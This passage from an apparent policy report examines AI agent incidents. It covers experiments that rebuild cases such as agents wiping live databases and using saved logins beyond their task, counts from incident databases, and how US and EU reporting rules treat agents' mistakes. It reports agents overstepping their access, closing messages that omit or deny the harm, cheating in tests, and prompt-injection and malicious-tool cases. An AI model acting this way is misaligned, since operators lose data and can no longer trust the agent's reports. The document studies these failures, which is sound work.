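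The two models agreed least on whether a decision by the agent had caused the harm. Their agreement on this label was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.88 on who the attacker was, if there was one. Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree on this same question about Kiro, and public reports often don't contain enough information to answer it.

### Rebuilding an incident with and without its cause

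A report that blames a shared database for a deletion makes a claim about cause and effect, and Wang and colleagues tested such claims by experiment. They built each incident offline, with invented data, in at least two versions. One contained the hazard that the report blamed. The other, called a matched control, kept the task and the tempting step but removed the hazard. After the agent had worked on each version, ordinary code inspected the files and records to decide whether harm had occurred. For a harm h and a hazard H, the effect is

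τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(not H)]

The "do" means the experimenters set the condition themselves instead of waiting to observe it. If τ is above zero, the hazard causes the harm in agents built on that model.

In the Replit rebuild, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search in a demo application during a code freeze. The project includes a file documenting that the test and live versions share one database. The automated tests begin by recreating a table in that database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database.

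Agents built on five current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions. Results varied widely by model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 60 repeated sessions, and its GPT-5.6-sol wiped nothing in three. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records in one of three sessions, so most of the wipes must have come from the other two models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the researchers ran GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside their makers' coding products, both asked for permission because of the freeze.

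The full study covered 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents. Depending on the model, agents caused harm in 18% to 33% of the sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of the controls. The controls make it very likely that the blamed hazards produced the harm, although Wang and colleagues found seven rebuilds whose controls differed in more than the hazard. The 18% to 33% range does not measure how often agents fail in ordinary work, because each of those sessions contained a hazard that had already led to a reported incident, and because the researchers picked a few incidents of each kind regardless of how common that kind was.

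Their 89% figure for reproduction is more generous. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 rebuilds. Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in another 23, and 16 more worked after changes such as giving the agent more turns or adding a missing product detail. The $441,000 wallet transfer recurred only with an older model, Llama-3.1-8B, so current models may no longer make that mistake. Twelve rebuilds never reproduced the harm, including one version of the Kiro deletion. The public reports on Kiro contain little about what led up to the harmful command, so this failure does not show that the reports were wrong.

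In the Medicare rebuild, the five models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the restricted part of an imitation portal in 14 of 15 sessions, and entered it in none of the 30 controls. This shows that agents will use a saved login that their task did not call for. It does not test the route OpenAI described, in which its agent got into the real portal without an account or a password.

Wang and colleagues also compared incidents with and without an attacker. The table gives the share of hazard sessions that ended in harm.

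| Model | No attacker (48 rebuilds) | Prompt injection (43 rebuilds) | All attacker cases (60 rebuilds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 37% |

The no-attacker rebuilds did more harm than the prompt injection rebuilds for all five models, though by only one percentage point for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Attack rebuilds as a whole did more harm than the no-attacker ones for three of the five models, mainly because of tools that were malicious or that somebody had altered after the user approved them. When the user installs such a tool, the agent has little reason to distrust it.

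### Why the agents took the harmful step

Differences between the rebuilt situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between the models explained 2%. An investigator would therefore learn more from the agent's task and permissions than from the name of the model.

To find out what mattered, the researchers changed one element at a time in rebuilds where a model had repeatedly caused harm. Without any change, the five models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions. In one variation, a note after each tool output named the hazard and its consequence, for instance that the tests would delete the live database. This cut harm to one session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the others. A note of equal length that did not mention the hazard left harm at 83% or higher. Repeating the user's rule was much less effective than naming the consequence, leaving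 harm at 67% to 80%.

In 64 of 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent read something that revealed the hazard but never mentioned the hazard in its own text before acting. This supports the study's explanation that agents often don't recognise the danger in an ordinary-looking step, although a model's text is an imperfect record of what caused its action.

The researchers also returned to the first harmful step in 208 sessions, changed one thing, and let the same model choose again. Removing the task's request for the step, or the pressure in the task, at least halved the harm in 63 sessions. A warning about the hazard at least halved it in 53 sessions, whether the warning came early or late. In 42 sessions, almost all with Gemini 3.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent kept causing harm even when a warning appeared right before the step. Some sessions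 had several causes, and some of the incidents involved attackers.

The 63 sessions make it harder to distinguish a person's mistake from an agent's choice. A user may ask for a step, such as running the tests, when neither the user nor the agent has noticed what it will destroy. The harm then comes from something in the environment that someone else may have set up months earlier.

Newer models may do somewhat better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 of the rebuilds, while the five earlier models ranged from 15% to 35% on the same 63. The other 45 rebuilds were unusable, mostly because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies. Requiring confirmation from a simulated user prevented all harm in the 27 sessions run with each model, but GPT-5.6-luna then finished only seven of its 27 tasks.

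In 77 of the 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's closing message left out the harm or denied it. The same happened in 18 of the 49 harmful sessions with GPT-5.6-luna. An operator who relied on such a message would not know there was anything to report.

### Counts from security companies

Companies that sell protection for AI agents have published their own totals, but they have a commercial reason to make the problem look large. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, and they disclose the same conflict of interest.

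In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026), who work for the data security company Cyera, counted 188 cases in which an AI system caused harm with no attacker. They started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, used a language model to clean and group them, and then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including the 188.

Cyera's count of 188 is hard to check. Its three main categories add up to 218 cases, and the article does not explain whether a case can belong to more than one. The article reports 19 cases of financial harm in its text but ten in its chart. Cyera also includes an exposure of customer records at Sears Home Services that it traces to badly configured storage or access controls, which can expose data without any decision by an agent. It presents its account of the Kiro deletion as settled, although Amazon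 disputes it.

The pattern in these cases is more useful than the total because it agrees with ROGUE-AI. Cyera counts 65 deletions of data or code among 137 cases of real-world damage, almost all by coding agents that could run destructive commands without confirmation. It found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which it attributes to companies giving their agents more freedom. More users, or more journalists looking for such stories, would also produce a rise.

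Manifold Security, another vendor, keeps a ledger of agents that took harmful actions their operators did not intend. It held 59 publicly reported incidents by 30 October 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* The definition also covers agents that attackers manipulated, and the ledger includes supply chain compromises, in which somebody tampers with software that others install, so 59 is not a count of incidents without an attacker.

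The ledger is more informative about disclosure. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to a public account was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full explanation of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. Parnes, an executive at the security company Mitiga, gives examples of similar delays. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. Parnes says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 accounts of incidents between July and October, and counts more than 80 incidents in a personal tally.

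The Orca AI Incident Archive held 354 records in September, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026), including 70 policy developments and 85 research records. Only 127 records had confirmed harm, so using the total to measure confirmed harm would overstate it almost threefold. The archive labelled 25 records as runaway agents.

### What the public databases collect

Cyera's researchers drew on two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Neither requires an incident to involve an attacker.

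The AI Incident Database groups press reports about the same event under one incident number. Its page on agents, *AI agent systems*, lists 34 reports under a single number for a spying campaign in which a group linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code. Counting reports would therefore measure press attention. The page also mixes attacks with other events, and Kumar and colleagues note that the database's labels for causes and for a system's autonomy are optional. A researcher who wants only incidents without an attacker has to read the entries.

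The OECD's monitor works mostly from news stories. Software groups them into events and labels them by harm, severity, country and the people affected. The monitor also includes hazards, which have not yet caused harm. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) classes the deletion as an incident because the agent's decision directly harmed the company and its customers. The entry's AI-generated summary records the loss of all backups and "significant data loss". The entry is dated 27 April, the day PocketOS's founder announced that Railway had recovered the data. An automatic summary of early news coverage can preserve early errors, and a statistician who relied on this one would count a permanent loss that did not happen.

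METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists a narrower set of 44 events in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intention. It excludes mistakes, such as an agent accidentally deleting the wrong folder. METR took 18 events from its own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the public ones, 21 came from the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more detail than other developers. METR also found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, but listed only those it considered most interesting. It warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

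These collections overlap. Kumar and colleagues searched existing incident databases, and Wang and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database for the Replit deletion. Finding the same famous cases in several collections is weak confirmation, because the collections often depend on the same few posts and news stories.

### Why none of this gives a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of harmful actions divided by the number of times agents acted. None of these sources records how many times agents acted, and no published count of agent tasks covers the same products and period as any of them. If agents completed a hundred million tasks in a year, 62 harmful incidents would be a tiny share, but the true rate could be many times higher if nearly all incidents went unreported.

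The first number is also incomplete. A deleted database stops a business within minutes, but false figures that an agent writes into a record may go unnoticed for months. Halamish and Tokarev expect their count to miss this kind of damage. Many companies have no reason to publish an internal failure. Kumar and colleagues searched in English, so they may have missed events elsewhere.

What counts as one incident also varies. The registry records each event or campaign once, however many victims it had. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved about 700 agents, can count as one incident, and so can an unwanted purchase of a dozen eggs.

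Surveys instead ask companies about their experience. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* reports a poll of cybersecurity leaders by the software company ServiceNow. The 88% is the share of firms that had at least one incident in a year, and the question as ITPro describes it does not exclude attacks. In the same poll, 38% of firms ran more than 1,000 agents. A firm with 1,000 agents that each do ten tasks a day would complete 3.65 million tasks a year, and one incident among them would put it in the 88%.

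The developers' own logs could supply both numbers. The transcript search that Anthropic described to the Australian inquiry came close, but its reported result covers only one kind of event at one country's government sites. It does not cover deletions or purchases, and outsiders have not checked it.

Other fields with long experience of incident reporting do not claim to measure rates either. Kumar and colleagues cite NASA's warning that reports to its voluntary aviation safety system cannot show the total frequency of events, and a warning in a public database of data breaches that legal reporting requirements skew its contents. If the law requires companies to report break-ins but not their own agents' mistakes, official statistics will overstate the share of harm caused by attackers.

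## Do US definitions of a cyber incident require an attacker?

No major US definition of a cyber incident mentions an attacker. Congress's definitions, first for federal agencies and later for critical infrastructure, refer to harm done "without lawful authority". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies with publicly traded shares, uses a similar phrase, "unauthorized occurrence". Bank regulators count damage regardless of its cause. An agent's mistake can therefore be an incident, but under most of these rules that depends on whether the agent had authority to do what it did.

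### The federal definition

Federal agencies use the definition in section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2014 to protect the government's own systems. The official text, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, covers two kinds of incident. One is an occurrence that "actually or imminently" endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or of the system that holds it, "without lawful authority". The other is "a violation or imminent threat of violation" of the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies (rules on what people may do with an organisation's computers).

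Much of the harm limb can cover an agent's mistake. It applies to an "occurrence", so it doesn't require identifying a person behind the event. Danger is enough even if no data are lost, and the danger may be only imminent, so some near misses qualify. The statute explains integrity as guarding against "improper" changes or destruction, and a deletion can be improper without being malicious. The words "without lawful authority" are harder to apply to an agent's mistake.

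The part of the definition that covers policy violations requires neither an attacker nor harm. An employee who sends work files to her private email account to finish a report at home may break an acceptable use policy, and that alone makes an incident, even if she meant well. An agent's action can also qualify if, for example, an agency's security policy forbids any person or program to use a credential issued for a different job. The PocketOS agent did this when it picked up a token meant for managing web addresses, so at such an agency the incident would have begun before the deletion. Without such a policy, the result is less clear. PocketOS had written rules for its coding agent, but a file of instructions to a program may not be a security policy.

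A court would probably limit the policy limb to information security, because the definition belongs to a set of provisions on that subject. Read literally, the limb would make any violation of law an incident, including an unlawful purchase, which is far too broad.

The two limbs also apply to some private firms, because the Department of Homeland Security repeats them in its purchasing rules, under *3004.470-2 Definitions*. Federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, while other organisations may do so voluntarily. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026), the form that CISA introduced on 9 November includes a question about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or insider threats. The form also uses MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. If an agency's own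 AI agent deleted its records, the agency would have an incident to report under the policy limb, but none of those four descriptions would fit it well.

### Where does an agent's authority come from?

Suppose an agent uses a valid token to delete a live database that nobody wanted deleted. The agent's authority could come from the token, the task or the system's owner.

A working credential is not enough to establish lawful authority. The PocketOS agent's token covered the whole account, and Railway's systems accepted its request on that basis. But a thief with a stolen password also has technical permission, without lawful authority. CISA's 2024 proposal for critical infrastructure lists access with a service provider's compromised credentials among the incidents that companies would probably have to report.

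If authority depends on the assigned task, the agent had none, because its job was routine work in a test environment and did not include deleting live data. Most people would judge a human assistant this way. But Congress put policy violations in a separate clause of the federal definition, which suggests that breaking an instruction is not the same as acting without lawful authority. An employee who deletes the wrong folder has made a mistake, but few people would call it unlawful. The argument isn't conclusive, because the policy clause would still be needed for violations that endanger nothing.

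Asking whether the system's owner gave permission produces the clearest answer when an agent enters somebody else's computer. Services Australia never gave OpenAI's agent permission to read the portal's internal files, and OpenAI's instructions could not give that permission. The answer is less clear when a customer lends an agent his login to a website he doesn't own. A federal appeals court considered an older version of this problem in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures had collected data from Facebook with Facebook users' consent, and the court held that this consent was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stop. When the operator owns the system, as PocketOS owned its data, whether the owner permitted the action depends again on the token and the task.

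In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted a related phrase in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. Prosecutors had charged a Georgia police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court sided with the sergeant, six to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or databases, and not by using permitted access for a bad purpose.

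Under this test, the PocketOS agent had access because its token opened the storage, and the agent that bought the eggs had access because it used the columnist's own account. The agent at the Medicare portal did not have access to the information it requested, because the portal had refused it. *Van Buren* therefore supports using the token to judge whether access was authorized when an agent damages its operator's own data.

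The comparison has limits. Prosecutors must show intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the Court worried that a broad reading would turn millions of ordinary employees into criminals. A duty to report does not make the reporting organisation a criminal, so there is less reason to read it narrowly. The Court also left open whether a written policy can restrict authorised access or whether only a technical barrier can. If a policy is enough, a system's owner could limit an agent's authority in writing, even where the agent's token allows more.

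### What critical infrastructure companies will have to report

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will apply to many more organisations. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The law requires them to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to concern after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks.

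The duty starts only when a final rule takes effect. CISA missed Congress's deadline and then its own target of September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The rule was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, and on 11 November, according to MeriTalk. The review can take up to 90 days (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*), so it could run until 30 December. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. That article presents the wording of the 2024 proposal as the final rule's, but CISA had not published the final text, so the details below could still change.

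CIRCIA's definition is less likely to change, because Congress wrote most of it. It takes only the harm part of the federal definition and drops the word "imminently", so an occurrence must actually endanger information or a system, without lawful authority. It leaves out the part about policy violations, so an agent that only broke the rules is not covered. Near misses don't have to be reported either. CISA gives blocked phishing messages and failed attempts to get into a system as examples. The failed attempt by OpenAI's agent to get data from Australia's health institute would not count.

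To be reportable, a cyber incident must also be substantial. CISA's proposal sets out four kinds of impact, any one of which is enough:

1. a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organisation's systems;
2. a serious effect on the safety and resilience of its operations, such as a greater risk that a chemical plant releases a hazardous substance;
3. a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
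4. unauthorised access that came through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud host or a software vendor.

CISA added that an incident with any of the first three impacts counts "regardless of cause". The phrase applies only to events that are already cyber incidents, and so already lack lawful authority. It does not extend the definition to a mistake by an agent acting with lawful authority. CISA's examples of causes are ransomware, compromised suppliers, attacks that overload a service and the use of unknown software flaws. The phrase keeps companies from escaping the reporting duty because an intruder used an unusual method.

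CISA requires a company to report if it reasonably believes that the harm came from activity without lawful authority, even if it has not confirmed the cause. Once it has confirmed the cause, it must report only if there was no lawful authority. Suppose the invented ticket company from earlier were large enough for CIRCIA to apply. On the first morning, it finds a table missing and a log line naming an engineer who denies involvement. It has good reason to suspect a break-in, so it would have to report within 72 hours. If it learned on the second day that its own agent had deleted the table with a valid password, it might no longer have to report. Two companies with identical deletions could therefore have different duties to report because one investigated faster.

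A company that reported early would have to send CISA any substantial new information, including the discovery that an agent was responsible. So CISA could learn of some incidents that had no attacker because the companies had first suspected one.

### Honest mistakes and the fear of too many reports

CIRCIA excludes an event "perpetrated in good faith" after a specific request from the system's owner or operator. CISA's examples are a contractor who accidentally misconfigures a device while doing contracted work, causing an outage, and an authorised test of a company's defences that goes wrong. An agent that misconfigures a server after an engineer asks it to change the settings closely resembles the contractor.

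Even if a program can act in good faith, the PocketOS agent does not meet the condition for the exclusion, because nobody had specifically asked it to delete anything. It is also unclear who is acting. Congress excluded acts by "an entity", and in discussing which organisations the rule covers, CISA cites a dictionary that defines an entity as a person or organisation that the law can bind. An agent does not fit that definition. If the agent is instead a tool of the company that runs it, the company would have to be responding to its own request.

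The exclusion also bears on the meaning of "lawful authority". A tester hired by the owner has permission to be in the system. If that general permission were enough, an accident during the test would never be a cyber incident, and Congress would not have needed the exclusion. The exclusion therefore suggests that someone with valid access can still cause harm "without lawful authority" by doing something the owner did not want. This supports judging an agent's authority by its task, and it weakens the opposite inference from the federal policy limb. But lawmakers often add an exclusion only to remove doubt. CISA describes a similar exclusion, for lawful government activity, as providing further clarity, since such activity already has lawful authority.

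It is thus still unclear whether a PocketOS-style deletion at a large hospital or utility would be reportable. CISA could settle this by adding one more example to the final rule, but it could not remove the "without lawful authority" requirement, because Congress put those words in the statute. CISA accepts that it may raise the threshold for a substantial incident but not lower it below the statutory minimum.

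Many companies want a higher threshold. When CISA asked for comments in 2022, before writing the proposal, several organisations, including the internet company Cloudflare and a group of banking associations, suggested limiting reports to incidents with malicious intent. Others wanted to limit them to confirmed incidents or actual harm. They feared that CISA would receive more reports than it could handle. The body that sets reliability standards for the North American electricity grid replied that a narrow definition could leave CISA with an incomplete picture of the threats. CISA proposed no limit based on intent and argued that the four impacts already excluded routine events.

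Participants raised the objection again at CISA's public meetings in June 2026, saying that the four impacts would bring in too much low-value information. Fein and colleagues report that CISA promised no changes but repeatedly asked for specific wording and objective criteria.

Counting agents' mistakes as incidents would not by itself produce too many reports, because most of the mistakes are too small to have a substantial impact. A stronger objection is that CISA mainly wants the reports to learn how adversaries work and warn their next targets, and a company's own agent is not an adversary. But a warning can also concern a shared weakness. Other Railway customers could have used a warning about tokens that delete storage without confirmation, whether the next program to misuse them was an agent or an intruder's script.

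### Public companies and banks

The SEC's 2023 rule requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* confirms that this duty will continue alongside CIRCIA. The SEC defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence, on or through the company's information systems, that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. The systems include ones the company uses but does not own, such as a database with a cloud host.

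In the release adopting the rule, the SEC wrote that an accidental occurrence may be unauthorised even if nobody has confirmed any malicious activity. Its example was a company that accidentally exposes customer data, letting people see it without permission. That differs from an agent's deletion because it involves outsiders who had no right to the data. But "unauthorized" is an easier test to meet than "without lawful authority". Nobody at PocketOS authorised the deletion in the ordinary sense of the word, and a listed company in the same position would be unwise to skip assessing whether the loss was material because the agent's token was valid.

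Banks have the broadest definition. The Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators require a bank to notify them within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred. They define a computer-security incident as an occurrence that causes actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, and the definition does not mention authority or intent. When they adopted the rule in 2021, the regulators explained that such incidents can come from hardware or software failures and staff errors as well as from attacks. One of their examples is a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages for customers and employees.

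The regulators first proposed something close to the two parts of the federal definition. After comments, they dropped potential harm and policy violations, which left a definition based on effects. Whether a bank must report an incident then depends mostly on severity. It must notify its regulator only if the incident has materially disrupted its services or business, or is reasonably likely to, or if a failure of the affected operations could threaten the country's financial stability. Firms that provide services to banks must warn the banks about serious disruptions lasting four hours or more. A bank can notify its regulator by email or phone, and the regulators prescribe no form. If a bank's agent deleted its customer accounts, the regulators would therefore learn of the deletion, but the bank's first notice would not have to mention the agent.

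Defence contractors must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, according to Mondaq. Their contract clause covers actions taken through computer networks that compromise a system or may harm it, and its definition of a compromise includes unintentional disclosure and loss.

### The three events under each rule

None of these rules applied to the real events, because PocketOS is a small private company, the columnist was a consumer, and Services Australia is an Australian government agency. The table shows how each rule would treat a similar event if the affected party were a federal agency, a covered infrastructure company, a listed company or a bank.

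| Rule | Agent deletes its operator's live data (PocketOS) | Agent makes a purchase nobody approved (eggs) | Agent enters another organisation's system (Medicare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal definition | Yes, if it broke a security policy; otherwise depends on authority | Only if it broke a relevant policy | Yes |
| CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | Depends on authority | No | A cyber incident, but perhaps not a substantial one |
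| SEC rule | Probably, if material | No | Yes, if material |
| Bank rule | Yes, if it seriously disrupts the bank | No | Only if it seriously disrupts the bank |

The purchase falls outside nearly all of these definitions because it harmed no data or systems. If an agency's acceptable use policy forbade AI agents to buy things, a purchase could count as a policy violation, but a consumer has no such policy and nobody to report to under these rules.

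The Medicare access most clearly lacked authority, yet it might not have to be reported to CISA under CIRCIA. CISA would typically treat lasting access by an outsider as a substantial loss of confidentiality, and even brief access could count if it reached something as valuable as administrators' credentials. Neither applies here, because OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen credentials or kept a way back in. The fourth impact doesn't apply because the agent did not get in through a compromised supplier.

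The remaining possible basis for reporting is disruption, because Services Australia took the portal offline itself. In CISA's view, an organisation that shuts down its own systems to contain a malicious incident must still report if the shutdown has a serious enough effect. It is uncertain whether this applies when an agent had no malicious intent, and the temporary loss of a statistics website is probably a minor disruption anyway. A federal agency would face no such doubt, because the federal definition sets no minimum severity.

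### An intrusion for one party and a malfunction for the other

Services Australia and OpenAI could give accurate but very different accounts of the Medicare access. From Services Australia's side, a visitor had got into files that were not public. The logs didn't show the visitor's motive, and it didn't affect the work of confirming the weakness, closing it and checking whether anyone had touched personal data. Every US definition based on authority would treat this as an ordinary intrusion.

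Nobody had broken into OpenAI's own systems, which were still running with their data intact. Its agent had received a harmless research question and picked a harmful way to answer it, and OpenAI needed to find out why and whether other agents had done the same. US cyber rules would generally not require a private operator to report this kind of malfunction. CIRCIA puts the duty to report on the organisation that experiences the incident. CISA's proposal explains that even a cloud provider whose compromised service harms its customers has to report only if CIRCIA covers it and the provider itself suffers a substantial impact. The SEC's definition likewise concerns harm to the company's own systems and information, although other disclosure rules might require a listed developer to tell investors about a serious break-in by its agents. A federal agency that ran such an agent would be in a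 different position, because the agent's conduct could break the agency's own policies.

OpenAI had documented the access about a month before Services Australia's staff found its email. A 72-hour clock like CIRCIA's depends on what the affected party believes, so it would have started no earlier than the day they found the email. Services Australia might have waited to start it until its staff confirmed the weakness four days later. A shorter deadline would not have helped, because OpenAI would have had no duty to report and Services Australia did not yet know about the access.

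Hugging Face, by contrast, disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely cause. If it had filed a report with CISA on the first day, it could only have described an unknown intruder.

The PocketOS deletion involved more parties, because the car rental firms suffered an outage at a supplier. If one of those firms were large enough for CIRCIA to cover it, CISA would expect it to report a serious disruption that began with a cyber incident at a supplier. CISA's example is a hospital that cannot operate because ransomware has hit the company that keeps its medical records. The rental firm would have to decide whether the deletion was a cyber incident, which depends on whether PocketOS's agent had authority, without having seen the agent's instructions or its token. Commenters had warned CISA that customers often know little about what happened further up the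 supply chain.

Under CISA's treatment of good-faith mistakes, a service provider's permission also counts for its customers. If a cloud provider approves a test of its own systems and the test accidentally cuts off its customers, neither the provider nor the customers have to report. By the same reasoning, if PocketOS had specifically asked for the database to be deleted, the rental firms would not have had to report, even though they would have faced the same disruption at their counters that Saturday.

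## Do European definitions, which turn on effect, cover more?

The main EU definitions do cover more, because they include accidents as well as attacks. If a European company's own agent deletes its database, the company usually doesn't have to work out whether the agent had authority to do so, whereas a US company often does. But an agent's mistake can meet a European definition without anyone having to report it, because each law covers only some organisations or some kinds of data, and two of them set a lower reporting threshold for suspected attacks than for accidents.

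Four laws matter most. NIS2, a 2022 directive that each member state writes into its own law, covers essential and important services such as energy, hospitals and cloud hosting. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers finance. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in nearly every sector. The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", mostly software and connected devices.

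| Law | Who must report | What counts | When a report is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Medium-sized and larger organisations in listed sectors | An event that compromises data or services | Early warning within 24 hours and fuller notice within 72, if the incident is significant |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | An unplanned event that compromises security and harms data or services | First notice within 24 hours at the latest, if the incident is major |
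| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the personal data | Accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or unauthorised disclosure or access | Within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The product's manufacturer | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Early warning within 24 hours and fuller notice within 72 |

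### Accidents in the four definitions

NIS2 defines an incident as an event "compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or of services that run on computer networks, as reproduced on the legal website Springlex in *Significant incidents with regard to cloud computing service providers* (2024). Authenticity means that data come from the source they appear to come from. The definition requires neither an actor nor a motive. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which sets detailed rules for cloud hosts and other digital providers, describes NIS2's security measures as an "all-hazards approach" against system failures, human error, malicious acts and natural phenomena. The list doesn't include an agent's bad decision, which falls somewhere between a system failure and a human error.

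An organisation has to report only significant incidents, which according to Springlex (2022) are those that cause, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The early warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects "unlawful or malicious acts". If its own agent was responsible, the organisation can answer no but must still report the incident, whereas a company under the US rule for critical infrastructure would not have to.

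NIS2 mostly leaves out small firms. It covers medium-sized and larger organisations in the listed sectors, plus some small ones with a key role in society or the economy, according to Hannes Snellman, a law firm that publishes the directive's text. Under EU rules, a firm is normally small if it has fewer than 50 employees and at most €10 million in turnover. A European firm like PocketOS could therefore be outside NIS2 because of its size alone.

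DORA covers events "unplanned by the financial entity", as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)595*. If a bank's AI agent deletes a database as a step in its own plan, the event still qualifies because the bank did not plan the deletion.

The test for a major incident is less neutral about causes. According to dora-docs' *Incident classification*, an unofficial guide, an incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves successful malicious and unauthorised access that may lead to data losses or crosses at least two thresholds, such as those for clients affected, downtime, data losses or cost. An intruder's access to a critical system can therefore be enough before much harm has occurred, whereas damage done by a bank's own agent has to cross two thresholds.

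The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful" loss or destruction of personal data, among other harms. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, gives accidental deletion as an example of a breach in its guidance and also counts a temporary loss of access. The deletion example weakens the objection a company might make that nobody breached its security if the agent used a valid token.

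The GDPR requires an organisation to notify its authority of a personal data breach, even one that affects a single person, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. An organisation that decides not to notify must still keep its own record of the breach, which the authority can ask to see. DORA similarly requires financial firms to record incidents too small to report. The GDPR's main limit is that it covers only personal data, so it does not apply when an agent deletes source code, price lists or stock records, however much the loss costs.

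The Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of the four that puts the reporting duty on the maker of the tool. Its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission. Half of the duty requires an attacker, because it covers actively exploited vulnerabilities, which the Act defines as weaknesses that a malicious actor has exploited without the system owner's permission.

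The other half, severe incidents, does not. An incident is severe if, for example, it damages or could damage the product's ability to protect important data or functions. Cursor, the code editor that PocketOS used, is installed software, so it is probably a product under the Act if its maker sells it in the EU. Whether a deletion like the one at PocketOS would be a severe incident depends on what failed. If the editor should have asked before running a destructive command and did not, the product failed to protect the data. If the agent made a bad choice with a token that the customer had left in a file, Cursor's maker could reply that the editor's security features had worked as designed. OpenAI's Operator ran on OpenAI's servers and may not be a product, because the Act leaves most purely online services to NIS2.

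### A deletion measured against the thresholds

A hypothetical company sells booking software online to car rental firms in the EU. It has 80 employees and a turnover of €12 million, so NIS2 covers it as a cloud provider. It has 1,000 customers, whose staff hold 19,000 accounts. Under the implementing regulation, users include both the customers and the people associated with them who use the service, so the company has 20,000 users.

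For cloud providers, the regulation replaces the directive's general wording with a closed list of criteria, and meeting one is enough. The company must report a direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. Its limit is €500,000, since 5% of its €12 million turnover is €600,000. The limits for affected users are 5% of the service's EU users or one million, whichever is lower, which here is 1,000. Other criteria cover stolen trade secrets, deaths, serious damage to health and suspected malicious access that could cause severe disruption.

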